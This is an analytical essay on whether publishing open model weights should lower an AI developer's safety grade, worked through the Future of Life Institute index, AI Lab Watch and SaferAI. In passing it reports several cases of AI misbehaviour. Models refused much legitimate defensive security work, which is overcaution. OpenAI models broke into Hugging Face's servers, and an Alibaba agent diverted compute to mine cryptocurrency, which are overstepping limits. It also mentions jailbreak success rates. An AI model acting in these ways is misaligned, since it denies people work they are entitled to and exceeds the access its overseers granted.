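# Should Releasing Model Weights Lower an AI Developer's Safety Score?

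## Open weights, safety scores and the dispute between them

An AI safety score is a grade that an outside group gives an AI developer based on its documents, test results and record. Some graded developers let people use their best models only through a service. Others publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Raters and developers disagree about whether publishing weights should lower the grade, and one developer spoke publicly about this disagreement in July 2026.

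That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a new edition of its ranking, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+. Mistral, a French developer that has published open models since 2023, came last with an F, scoring 0.33 on a scale where the top grade is worth 4.3. In a statement included in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the report's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own.

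Mistral made two arguments. The first was that enterprises using its open-weight models decide how to deploy and fine-tune them (train them further on their own data), and can add the safety controls their setting requires. On this view, a rater who looks for safeguards only at the developer will miss those that a bank or a hospital has put around its own copy. In October, when it introduced its Large 4 model, Mistral added that refusals imposed by a provider can block legitimate security research, whereas an organisation that hosts the model itself can work under its own policies. In one such case, in July, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the platform's staff tried to respond with the help of Anthropic's models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, those models refused much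 of the work, and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The argument is weaker for people who download a model and want no controls. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in September that the company gives the businesses it works with monitoring systems for their AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). But a person who downloads the weights from a public site need not become a customer or install a monitor.

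Mistral's second argument is that it is a risk to have "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and that open, independently scrutinised models are the check on that power. This goes further than the first argument, which gives a rater reason to drop a deduction if customers do supply the missing safeguards. If openness itself limits a danger, a rater might have reason to award points for it. Others also made the case for openness that summer. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered an open letter on the importance of open-weight models, alongside another that called for controls on the pace of AI development.

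Neither argument shows that publishing weights lowered Mistral's grade. The Future of Life Institute made three recommendations to the company: publish a safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety, and improve weak results on safety benchmarks. None was to withhold weights. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and Sabina Nong, who led the gathering of evidence, both cautioned against reading the ranking as a contest between open and closed developers. Krishan also points to the nearly identical scores of xAI, a closed developer, and DeepSeek, an open one. Still, the three companies that the institute lists as publishing the weights of their frontier models (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) all finished in the bottom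 five. That pattern could come from a penalty on openness, weak safety work at those companies, or both.

### Weights, services and safeguards

*Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, defines a model's weights as numerical parameters that set how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters. Anyone with a model's weights and the necessary hardware can run the model and train it further without asking its developer.

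A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send it text through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs call the model) and receive its reply, but never the weights. Some closed developers also sell hosted fine-tuning, in which a customer adapts a model on the company's platform while the core safety filters stay on. Developers can therefore offer some customisation without releasing the weights.

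The terms "open-weight" and "open source" overlap, and people often use them interchangeably. Axios reported a complaint about "open-source" efforts, while Mistral's own statement called its models "open weight". Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and redistribute. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and at least a good account of the training data, under a licence with the same freedoms. Many developers publish only the finished weights, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot retrace how the developer made it. This matters to anyone who argues that openness allows scrutiny. The difference matters much less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and retrain the model.

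Mistral moved Large 4 from API access to open weights within a month. On October 6, 2026, it opened a preview through its own API and withheld the weights while cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model for dangerous behaviour. It published the weights on Hugging Face on October 29. Until then, Mistral could have filtered requests, closed accounts or withdrawn the model, but it had no such control over copies on other people's machines once the weights were public.

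Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, presents this as an advantage. After a US export-control directive in June forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks, Stock told Nolan that nobody can cut off access in that way once weights are public. CFG treats the same property as the central hazard of open-weight release, because nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

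Protections against misuse also come in two kinds, and release affects them differently. Developers train model safeguards, such as refusing to help with a weapon, into the model itself. Service safeguards surround a hosted model and include filters on requests and replies, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding tool to try to break into about thirty targets. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could take these steps because it ran the service. Service safeguards can also fail. OpenAI banned the account of a user who opened a second one and committed a mass shooting in Canada eight months after the ban.

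When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model safeguards are included but the service safeguards are not. The model safeguards last until someone trains them away, and a model's tamper resistance is how well they withstand that training. In these terms, Mistral's first argument is that its customers can build their own service safeguards.

### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric is the written scheme by which a rater turns evidence into a grade. Its smallest unit is the indicator, a single item on which the rater gathers evidence and forms a judgement, for example whether independent experts tested a model before its release. A weighting is the share of the total that an indicator carries. (It has nothing to do with a model's weights, although the word is nearly the same.) If indicator *i* receives the grade *gᵢ* and has the weighting *wᵢ*, and the weightings add up to 1, the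 total is

*S* = *w₁g₁* + *w₂g₂* + … + *wₙgₙ*

A designer who decides that open-weight release should count toward a safety score must also decide how heavily to weight it, because the weighting determines how much release can change the total. If grades run from 0 to 4 and the release indicator has a weighting of 0.05, the gap between the best and worst grades on that indicator changes the total by 0.2 points. With a weighting of 0.25, the same gap changes the total by a full point, the difference between a B and a C.

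Some rubrics leave part of the weighting to reviewers. The Future of Life Institute sorts 37 indicators into six domains and lets each expert reviewer judge how much the indicators within a domain matter. It then averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averages the domains to get the overall score. Reviewers can therefore give more weight to what they find most serious, but a company cannot work out from the published rubric how much any one practice lowered its score.

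Releasing weights can lower a score even when no indicator mentions release. For example, a company whose models run mostly on other people's computers has few accounts to watch, so it will do badly on an indicator of whether the developer detects misuse and bans the accounts responsible, however conscientious it is. Other indicators can favour release. The institute's indicator on user privacy takes into account whether users can run a powerful model privately, which public weights make possible. Mistral's word "penalises" could thus refer to a deliberate deduction or to a side effect of indicators written with hosted models in mind. A designer can delete a deduction but would have to rewrite the indicators to remove a side effect.

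### Care, risk and harm

A designer has to decide what a safety score measures before deciding how much release should lower it. The score could measure the care that a developer takes, the risk that its models create, or the harm that people have observed. These measures can easily give different results. If two companies publish identical models, one after months of testing for help with weapons and hacking and the other on the afternoon that training ends, the models create the same risk even though the first company took more care. If a careful company publishes a small translation model and, a year later, a model that can break into computer networks, the second release creates more risk even though the company was equally careful. A reckless company with a dangerous model may, through luck, have caused no observed harm so far.

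If a safety score measures how careful a company is, publishing weights does not in itself lower the score, unless one believes that releasing a sufficiently capable model is careless however thoroughly the company prepares. The score depends on whether the company tested the model first, considered what people might do with an altered copy, and would have withheld the weights if the results had been bad. Mistral's weeks of outside testing before the Large 4 release are some evidence of such care, though a rater would still want to know what the testers found and whether any finding could have stopped the release.

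The answer changes if the score measures risk, because release removes the developer's service safeguards and its power to withdraw the model, and diligence beforehand does not bring them back. How much this matters depends on what the model can do and on its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the models and information that people already have. The deduction may be close to zero for a weak model, but it is harder to settle for a strong one because both sides can cite the same test results. Mistral reports that Large 4 scores 82% on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it, while several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task. A defender who needs to prove that a flaw exists would call those refusals an obstacle, but someone rating misuse risk might well count them as working safeguards.

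Some safety scores measure only how models behave under test. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) will extract help with chemical weapons. The chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Open-weight models can score badly on such tests even if the scoring has no rule about release. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that they fared worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. But jailbreak tests don't measure what someone could do by retraining the weights, which release makes possible.

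If the score measures observed harm, releasing weights doesn't lower it until someone is hurt and an investigator traces the injury to the model. Harm from open models is harder to observe than harm from closed ones, so this test is less fair than it sounds, even though it relies on events rather than forecasts. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would have had no logs to examine, and the incident might never have been recorded. A short list of known harms from open models is therefore weak evidence that the harms are few. CFG similarly notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this does not show they are safe.

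Existing rubrics often mix these measures. In the Future of Life Institute's Risk Assessment domain, an A requires both comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations and "no serious harm potential". The first condition concerns the developer's care, while the second concerns the model. A company that tested a powerful model to that standard, found that it could do serious harm, and published both the findings and the weights would meet the first condition but fail the second. The scale has no rule for which condition should take priority.

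### Four candidate rules

Four rules cover most of the ways a safety score could treat an open-weight release. Under a flat penalty, the rater deducts points for any such release, whatever the model can do. Under a capability threshold, the rater deducts points only when the model's measured dangerous abilities exceed a set level. Under a conduct test, the rater judges how the developer decided on and prepared the release, and deducts points only if it was careless. Under the fourth rule, the rater deducts nothing but reports beside the score whether the weights are public, much as Gray Swan labels each model's weights as closed or open.

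The rules also differ in the evidence they need. For a flat penalty or a separate label, a rater only has to check whether the weights are available for download, which takes minutes. A capability threshold requires trustworthy results from tests of dangerous abilities, and someone has to set the threshold. A conduct test depends on records of what the developer knew and did before it released the weights, and the developer holds much of that evidence.

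## How much the Future of Life Institute's index takes off for released weights

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts, and it told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit the way it develops models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. A penalty is easier for an outsider to measure than a poor fit, but readers can check both complaints against the Summer 2026 report because the Future of Life Institute published the evidence sheets its reviewers graded from.

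The institute divides its 37 indicators among six domains. Information Sharing has ten, Current Harms nine and Risk Assessment six, while Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each. All six domains count equally toward the overall grade. Each of the seven reviewers gives every company one letter grade for each domain that matches their expertise, rather than grading individual indicators. The institute keeps those letters confidential, so outsiders can't look up how much Mistral lost by publishing its weights. They can still calculate how large the deduction could have been, and compare companies to see whether reviewers seem to have made a large one.

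### The indicator on fine-tuning

One indicator under Current Harms, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", deals with release directly. Reviewers consider whether a company prevents people from removing a model's protections by training it further. The institute distinguishes hosted fine-tuning from a full release of weights, after which users may disable every protection unless the model has tamper-resistant controls. It reasons that released weights may let malicious actors make "uncensored or harmful versions", while hosted fine-tuning allows customisation but keeps the guardrails. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or release, the institute assumes that outsiders can neither fine-tune its models nor obtain their weights.

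Under this wording, an open-weight developer could do well by publishing a model whose safeguards survive retraining. The Future of Life Institute recorded no such safeguards at the three companies that released the weights of the flagship models it assessed them on. Its entries for all nine companies are below, with each company's grade for the whole domain.

| Company and flagship | Flagship's weights | What else the entry records | Current Harms |
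|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Withheld | Hosted fine-tuning of an older, smaller model, with safety mitigations | B- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Withheld | Open gpt-oss models; hosted fine-tuning, now winding down | C |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Withheld | Open Gemma models; hosted fine-tuning of other Gemini models, with safety mitigations | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Withheld | Open Llama models, without tamper-resistant safeguards | D- |
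| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Public | No tamper-resistant safeguards | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Withheld | Other Qwen models open, without tamper-resistant safeguards | C- |
| xAI, Grok 4.2 | Withheld | Grok 1 open, without tamper-resistant safeguards | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Public | No tamper-resistant safeguards | D- |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Public | No tamper-resistant safeguards | F |

Five of the six companies that withheld their flagship had published the weights of other models. The institute labels those models "non-frontier" and records the company's frontier weights as protected. Mistral had no stronger model to withhold, so the release of Large 3 counts in full against the company. The institute's notes on the non-frontier models are also uneven. It points out that Llama, Grok 1 and the open Qwen models lack tamper-resistant safeguards, but doesn't say whether Gemma or gpt-oss have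 them.

The index sets its threshold at each company's own best model, not at a measured level of danger, and it doesn't apply a flat penalty to every release. Two companies could therefore publish equally dangerous models and get different entries because one of them keeps a stronger model closed. A company could also improve its entry by training a better closed model, without withdrawing the open one. Meta's position is close to this. The institute lists Llama 4 Maverick as an open model with no tamper-resistant safeguards, but it counts Meta's frontier weights as protected because Muse Spark is closed.

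A company's flagship is a reasonable stand-in for danger if all the flagships are about equally capable. But the institute considered continued investment and regional representation as well as capability when it chose companies in April 2026. At that time, DeepSeek had not yet released V4 and had no model in the top ten of the ranking the institute used. The institute also could not easily have replaced the relative threshold with one based on test results. In its table of dangerous-capability tests, Large 3 is marked "Not Mentioned" for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risk, so reviewers had no results from Mistral to compare with a threshold.

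### Indicators that favour release

Current Harms also contains an indicator, User Privacy, in which downloadable weights count in a company's favor. For this indicator, the Future of Life Institute considers whether a company trains on users' conversations by default and whether users can run its most powerful model privately. All nine companies train on at least some users' inputs by default, so downloadable weights are one of the few things in the indicator that distinguish them. A hospital that runs Mistral's Large 3 on its own servers does not have to send patient records to the company.

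Mistral may not have received this credit, because the table seems to contain a mistake. The row on private hosting has eight entries for nine companies. Those entries match, word for word and in order, the row in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, which covered eight companies and did not include Mistral. The institute probably carried the old row over without updating it. Read in the same order, the row lists Meta as having frontier weights that users can host privately and has no entry for Mistral. The fine-tuning table two pages earlier has the right answer, and its entry for Muse Spark contradicts the one for Meta here, but reviewers who relied on the privacy table would have seen a benefit for Meta that no longer existed and none for Mistral.

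A new indicator on major safety incidents probably helps open-weight developers too, though its definition doesn't mention weights. The institute lists cases for Anthropic and OpenAI in which people misused a hosted service, including the espionage campaign Anthropic discovered on its own platform. For the three companies with open flagship models, it lists an unsecured database at DeepSeek, excessive data collection by a Z.ai chatbot, and the theft of 450 of Mistral's code repositories. None of these three incidents involved misuse of a downloaded model. Such misuse may have been rare or gone untraced. The institute concedes that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents "likely understates the true scope of harm".

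### How large the deduction could be

Suppose that reviewers gave all nine indicators in Current Harms the same weighting. This is an assumption: the institute imposed no weightings, and the published grades do not reveal the ones that reviewers used. If a company's grade on the fine-tuning indicator then rose from F to A, a swing of four points, its domain score would rise by 4/9, or 0.44. The domain makes up a sixth of the total, so the overall score would rise by 0.07. More generally,

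Δ*S* = *w* × Δ*g* / 6

where *w* is the indicator's weighting within Current Harms and Δ*g* is the change in the company's grade on it.

Mistral's overall score would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, which is still an F. The lowest passing grade, a D-, starts at 0.70. (The institute appears to round down, since xAI got an F with 0.65.) To reach 0.70 through the fine-tuning indicator alone, Mistral would need 0.37 more points overall, or 2.22 more in Current Harms. A four-point increase on that indicator would be enough only if the indicator made up about 56% of the domain. The table shows the same calculation for all three companies with open flagships.

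| Indicator's weighting in Current Harms | Added to overall score | Mistral | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as published | – | 0.33 (F) | 0.47 (F) | 0.88 (D-) |
| 11%, all indicators equal | 0.07 | 0.40 (F) | 0.54 (F) | 0.95 (D-) |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.46 (F) | 0.60 (F) | 1.01 (D) |
| 35% | 0.23 | 0.56 (F) | 0.70 (D-) | 1.11 (D) |
| 56% | 0.37 | 0.70 (D-) | 0.84 (D-) | 1.25 (D) |

With equal weightings, no company's letter grade or place in the ranking changes. Z.ai's grade is more sensitive than Mistral's because its score is closer to a grade boundary. Giving release a weighting of 18% would be enough to make the difference between Z.ai's D- and a D, and reviewers might well have gone that high. Axios points out that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, and a reviewer who worries most about irreversible steps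 could reasonably give release a fifth of the domain's weight. The panel as a whole is much less likely to have given it 56%, which would be more than the combined weight of four safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use.

These figures also favor the complaint, because they compare an F on the indicator with an A. A designer could remove the penalty by deleting the indicator, and a company's domain score would then be the average of the other eight. Mistral got an F in Current Harms, which means it scored below 0.70. Even if reviewers gave it zero for fine-tuning, deleting the indicator would have added less than 0.09 to its domain score and less than 0.02 to its total, assuming equal weightings.

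Even if every reviewer had given Mistral an A for the whole of Current Harms, its overall score would have been between about 0.88 and 1.00, roughly a D-, whatever the weightings were. Its grades in the other five domains were too low for a higher score.

### Open and closed flagships compared

If reviewers had deducted heavily for release, companies with open flagships should have done visibly worse in Current Harms than companies with closed ones. The three with open flagships did do worse on average, but each got the same grade as a company with a closed one. Z.ai matched Alibaba at C-, DeepSeek matched Meta at D-, and Mistral matched xAI at F.

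Two of these pairs are poor evidence because the closed company in each had a bad record. Reviewers criticised xAI over its image generator, which people used to make sexualised pictures of minors. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a $375 million jury finding. Meta and xAI may have lost as many points for those harms as DeepSeek and Mistral lost for other reasons, including releasing their weights.

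Z.ai and Alibaba make a better comparison. Both are Chinese companies under the same watermarking rules, both train on users' data by default, and each did better on two of the four safety benchmarks. Z.ai released the weights of its flagship model, while Alibaba withheld its own. Both got a C- in the domain, so their scores are within 0.30 of each other. If all indicators had equal weight, a full four-point difference on the fine-tuning indicator would have put them 0.44 apart. Other differences between the companies could have hidden a deduction. For example, one of Alibaba's agents diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training, although reviewers credited the company with handling this properly. Alibaba might also have lost some marks on the fine-tuning indicator for its open Qwen models, which would shrink the expected gap. Still, if the panel had penalized release heavily,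 the effect should have been easiest to see between these two companies.

Meta's grades can be compared over time, whereas Mistral entered the index only in Summer 2026. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) lists Meta among the seven companies in the second edition, published in July 2025. In the Winter 2025 edition, published that December, the Future of Life Institute recorded Meta's frontier weights as available for private hosting and gave the company a D+ in Current Harms, with a score of 1.33. By the next edition, Meta's flagship was the closed Muse Spark. Current Harms had seven indicators in Winter 2025. If they were weighted equally, a full penalty for release would have lowered Meta's score in the domain by 0.57 points, and closing the flagship should have restored most of that. Instead, Meta's grade in the domain fell to a D-, a drop of at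 least a third of a point.

Several other things changed at the same time:

- The institute added the indicators on safety incidents and military use, and Meta's entry under incidents includes allegations that it let minors use romantic and sexual chatbots.
- Muse Spark had no results on any of the four safety benchmarks, so reviewers had nothing to go on for nearly half of the domain's indicators.
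- The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, with two departures and one arrival.
- Meta answered the institute's survey in 2026, having skipped it in 2025.

Meta's fall makes it unlikely that releasing weights had been lowering its grade by much. Because so much else changed, the fall does not show that release carried no penalty, and it certainly does not show that closing a model lowers a grade. Z.ai's grade in Current Harms rose from a D to a C-, and it was publishing its frontier weights at the time of both editions.

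Meta's overall score also rose, from 1.10 to 1.32, despite the fall in Current Harms. The rise came from higher grades in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. None of these domains has an indicator for whether the weights are public. Between the two assessments, Meta had published a new safety framework and a long report on its tests of Muse Spark.

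### Where Mistral lost its points

Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in Information Sharing. It failed Safety Frameworks because it has not published a framework. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, under which companies should set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they will stay below them, but the Future of Life Institute found no Mistral document that does so. Developers that release weights can still write a framework. Meta's covers both open and closed release, and requires safeguards for an open-weight model to withstand people who alter its behaviour "through continued training". Meta received a C- in the domain. The same grade would have raised Mistral's overall score by at least 0.17, more than twice the gain from an A on fine-tuning under equal weightings.

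The Risk Assessment grades follow the same pattern. The institute looks for tests of dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, independent review, and rewards for people who report flaws. Mistral's entries for dangerous-capability tests are blank, and it got an F. Alibaba also published no such tests and got an F, even though it kept its flagship model closed. In Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

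Answering the institute's survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, and Mistral did not answer it. If those ten counted equally, a four-point swing on the survey would change the overall score by 0.067, compared with 0.074 for fine-tuning. By this estimate, Mistral lost nearly as much for not answering the survey as for publishing its weights.

In Current Harms itself, Mistral had the worst average on all four safety benchmarks. Its average was the lowest on three of them and the highest on the dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, where lower scores are better.

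| Benchmark | Mistral | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Closed flagships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87–0.98 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.77–0.93 |
| TrustLLM | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 69.3 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 34.8–57.7 |

The complaint about poor fit is partly right here. AIR-Bench measures how often the bare model appropriately refuses requests that break regulations or company policies, so it misses any controls that Mistral's customers add. But Z.ai's model, which anyone can also download, scored highest of all the models tested. Mistral therefore chose a low refusal rate for its model, and open release did not force it to.

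Some of Mistral's other low marks are not obviously connected to refusals or customers' controls. On MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, Mistral scored 58.6 and Z.ai 15.8 (lower is better). Mistral also had the worst result on a test of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An organisation that deploys Large 3 can filter out questions about weapons, but it would struggle to filter out answers given with misplaced confidence.

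### What reviewers have written about openness

The clearest objection to open weights in the two latest editions concerns Meta. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised the company to foster a culture that takes frontier risks more seriously, "including a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". The institute did not tie this criticism of release to a particular dangerous ability. It gave no such advice to DeepSeek or Z.ai, although it recorded their frontier weights as available too. Its recommendations to those two companies were about missing frameworks, weak benchmark results and whistleblowing policies.

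By Summer 2026, the index no longer included the advice to Meta, and Meta's flagship was no longer open. The Future of Life Institute did not advise any of the three companies with open flagships to withhold weights, and the reviewer comments it quotes on Current Harms are about benchmarks, documented harms and military work. This is only weak evidence that reviewers didn't lower grades for released weights, since they can mark a company down without explaining why. The domain's grading scale defines an F as "minimal or ineffective safeguards" and uncontrolled serious harms, and a reviewer who expects people to strip the safeguards from any open model could apply that description to all three companies. Z.ai's C- suggests that most of the panel did not.

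## How other ratings treat release, and the reasons their designers give

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers rarely explain their grades, but Zach Stein-Perlman had to defend his scoring of open weights in public. In 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored the leading AI companies on what they were doing about extreme risks. He ran it alone, without funding, and asked readers of the forum LessWrong for criticism. Some of them made the same complaint that Mistral made two years later about a different index.

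### The dispute over AI Lab Watch

One of the site's categories was deployment, meaning how a company makes its models available. A company could meet the first criterion by keeping its most powerful models private or offering them through an API. A company that released weights could also meet it by stating in advance what risk-assessment result would make it stop releasing them.

The other criteria undid much of this. They required protections such as "know your customer" (KYC) checks, in which a company verifies who its users are, and enforcement against users who break the rules. No developer can consistently impose either on people who have downloaded its model. Suppose a category had five equally weighted criteria and four of them required a hosted service. A company that assessed risks excellently and then published its weights could score at most 20%, while an equally careful company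 with a closed model could score 100%.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and posts as Dan H, objected that the category seemed to be "penalizing organizations if they open source", which he found odd because open-sourcing was "not clearly bad right now". He also disliked the label "Deployment", which had led him to expect something about output filters. He thought a category that mainly penalized openness should have a name that made this clear.

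Hendrycks also disputed the site's description of Meta as releasing all of its weights. Meta was withholding many image and video models because of deepfakes. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the company would decide whether to open-source a model after looking at what it and others observed and what it could mitigate. Hendrycks took this as a sign that Meta was weighing drawbacks and benefits. The withheld models are decent evidence of that, although deepfakes are far from the extreme risks the site was about. The quotation is weaker evidence, because Zuckerberg named no result that would stop a release, and the first criterion required one.

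The words "right now" limit Hendrycks's objection to the open models of 2024. A reader could agree with it and still want a deduction for releasing a model that can break into computer networks. His argument counts against a flat penalty for releasing weights, but not against one that applies only above a capability threshold.

A second commenter, who had earlier given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, at first thought Hendrycks was wrong, then reread the criteria and called the problem "a bug". The commenter found two faults: some of the required measures were impossible with open weights, and others were not worthwhile for current models, which posed little risk, yet the criteria seemed to depend on whether a company already had them in place. The second fault also hurts closed developers, since a company with a weak hosted model loses points for skipping identity checks that it doesn't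 yet need. Correcting it removes most of the first fault as well, because a developer that can't carry out identity checks would no longer lose points for lacking them on a weak model.

The commenter proposed giving credit to any company with a credible plan "to do this when models are actually powerful". A company with an excellent risk-assessment policy could then release weights whenever the benefits outweighed the harms, without losing points. The commenter thought releasing Meta's Llama 3 70B would probably be good if the release was part of a good overall policy, set no bad precedent and revealed no secrets about the model's architecture. The proposal combines a capability threshold with conditions that mostly concern the developer's conduct.

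Stein-Perlman largely agreed. He conceded that some statements on his site conflicted with the principle, including one that the criteria "require keeping weights private". He suggested expanding a criterion such as "use KYC" so that a company would also get credit if it could say or demonstrate that it was prepared to use KYC, had a capability or risk threshold for starting, and had not set that threshold too high. He said he had put little effort into such details because he didn't think they would change any company's score.

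He was presumably right about the scores, if no company that published its weights had a credible plan of this kind. A rubric's wording matters even when it doesn't change any grades, because companies read it to find out how to improve. An open-weight developer would have learned from the original criteria that it had to close its models, and from the revised ones that it could instead write down a threshold and prepare to act on it.

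Preparing to act is harder for an open-weight developer than the revised wording suggests. A company with a closed model can introduce identity checks on the day it discovers that the model is dangerous, but a company that publishes weights has to test each model before release and withhold those above the threshold, and it needs a hosted service to offer them on instead. Mistral has such a service, but a developer that only uploads files would have to build one or keep the model to itself.

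### Points for promises

If a rating gives credit for plans, a company might earn points just by saying that it will do something, a problem raised in the same thread. Stein-Perlman's phrase was "say/demonstrate", and a great deal depends on which of the two a rater requires. One reply insisted that promises should earn nothing for security, and that a company should have to show that its model weights are actually secure. The writer of that reply could think of no fully convincing way to show that a company merely has the capacity to secure them. The closest was a server that well-resourced penetration testers (people hired to break in) had failed to breach.

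Hendrycks had raised a similar complaint about another category, which awarded points for voluntary commitments. He called such commitments easily breakable and thought the amount of credit for "lipservice" was odd. His two objections are hard to satisfy together. If a rater gives no credit for intentions, only existing protections can count, and an open-weight developer has fewer of those. A rater could satisfy both objections without relying on promises by testing the models directly and deducting nothing while they remain weak. But then a company that would stop releasing weights after a dangerous test result scores the same as one that would publish anything.

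Stein-Perlman added a harder case, in which a company releases a risky model on purpose because it believes that informing or alarming the public will do more good than the release does harm. He thought a perfectly responsible company could conceivably do this, and wondered whether it should get full points. He also noted that capturing every such nuance makes a rubric less simple and legible. In practice, any company could claim this motive, and a rater would have little means of checking.

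He also conceded that the deployment criteria mostly did not work well for companies behind the frontier, which bears on smaller open-weight developers. It could be reasonable for such companies not to have built the protections yet, he wrote, and even a company that could build them might have difficulty proving it.

A different reader asked for a version of the scorecard with adjustable weightings, and Stein-Perlman said he would make a simple spreadsheet. That would let people who reject the deduction for release remove it and see the resulting scores, though it would not settle whether the deduction is deserved.

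### The 2025 rewrite

Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard in May 2025 and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he had redone the content "from scratch". The announcement does not mention open weights, so it contains no reason for scoring them either way.

The new misuse category is narrower than the old deployment one. It covers whether companies are preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse of models deployed through an API, once models are capable of enabling a catastrophe. Each limit addresses a complaint from 2024. Companies no longer lose points for lacking protections that today's models don't need, and because the category covers only API deployment, it no longer includes explicit pressure to keep weights private.

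The narrower scope may still put a developer with no API at a disadvantage, because it has little to be scored on in the category. It could also give too much credit to a company like Mistral, which offers Large 4 both through its own API and as a download. Read literally, a category about API misuse would let Mistral earn points for filtering requests on its service, even though anyone refused there could download the same model and run it themselves. A designer can avoid this by scoring the least protected route to each model, which is always the download for a company that publishes the weights of its best model.

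Stein-Perlman did not "feel great about the numbers" in the new scorecard either, and said he mostly saw it as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean, and another asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author doubted them. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. His doubts are consistent with the rule of reporting release beside the score, because a rater who follows it doesn't have to guess how many points to deduct for release.

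### Ratings of frameworks and commitments

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies' safety frameworks, their policies for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Its assessors have applied 65 criteria to the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 summit in Seoul. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest improvements, so a company can trace a low total to particular passages.

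SaferAI grades a document, so publishing a model's weights does not by itself change a company's score. In its July 2025 ratings, SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, although Meta was releasing the weights of its flagship model at the time and Google DeepMind was not. Meta's higher score makes a large deduction for openness unlikely.

Openness can still affect the score indirectly. A company that intends to publish weights can promise few safeguards that depend on hosting the model itself. Its framework has to rely on testing before release, tamper resistance and a stated level of danger above which it will withhold the model. A rater that rewards the number and detail of safeguards may therefore give it a lower score. Developers may be able to address this by setting a separate standard for open-weight safeguards, as Meta's later framework does.

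The drawback of grading a company's document is that the company may not follow it. A company could set a sensible threshold, find that a model exceeds it, and publish the weights anyway without lowering a score based only on the text.

A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to scoring behaviour. It graded sixteen companies on eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onward, based on their public disclosures. One commitment was to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, compared with 53% across all eight, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero on it.

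Because the commitment applies to "unreleased" models, a company breaks it by letting a thief take a model it meant to keep, but not by deliberately publishing one. An open-weight developer therefore loses no marks under this commitment for releasing a model. Any developer, open or closed, can still get a low mark by not disclosing its security measures, because a study of public disclosures gives no credit for what a company keeps to itself.

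Anyone who builds a rubric on this commitment has to decide how to score a company that publishes all its model weights. Suppose the eight commitments count equally and the company averages 60% on the other seven. Its total is 52.5% if the rater gives it zero for weight security, 60% if the rater treats the item as inapplicable, and 65% if the rater gives it full marks. The choice can change the total by up to 12.5 percentage points, and a rater could make it without discussing whether openness is safe.

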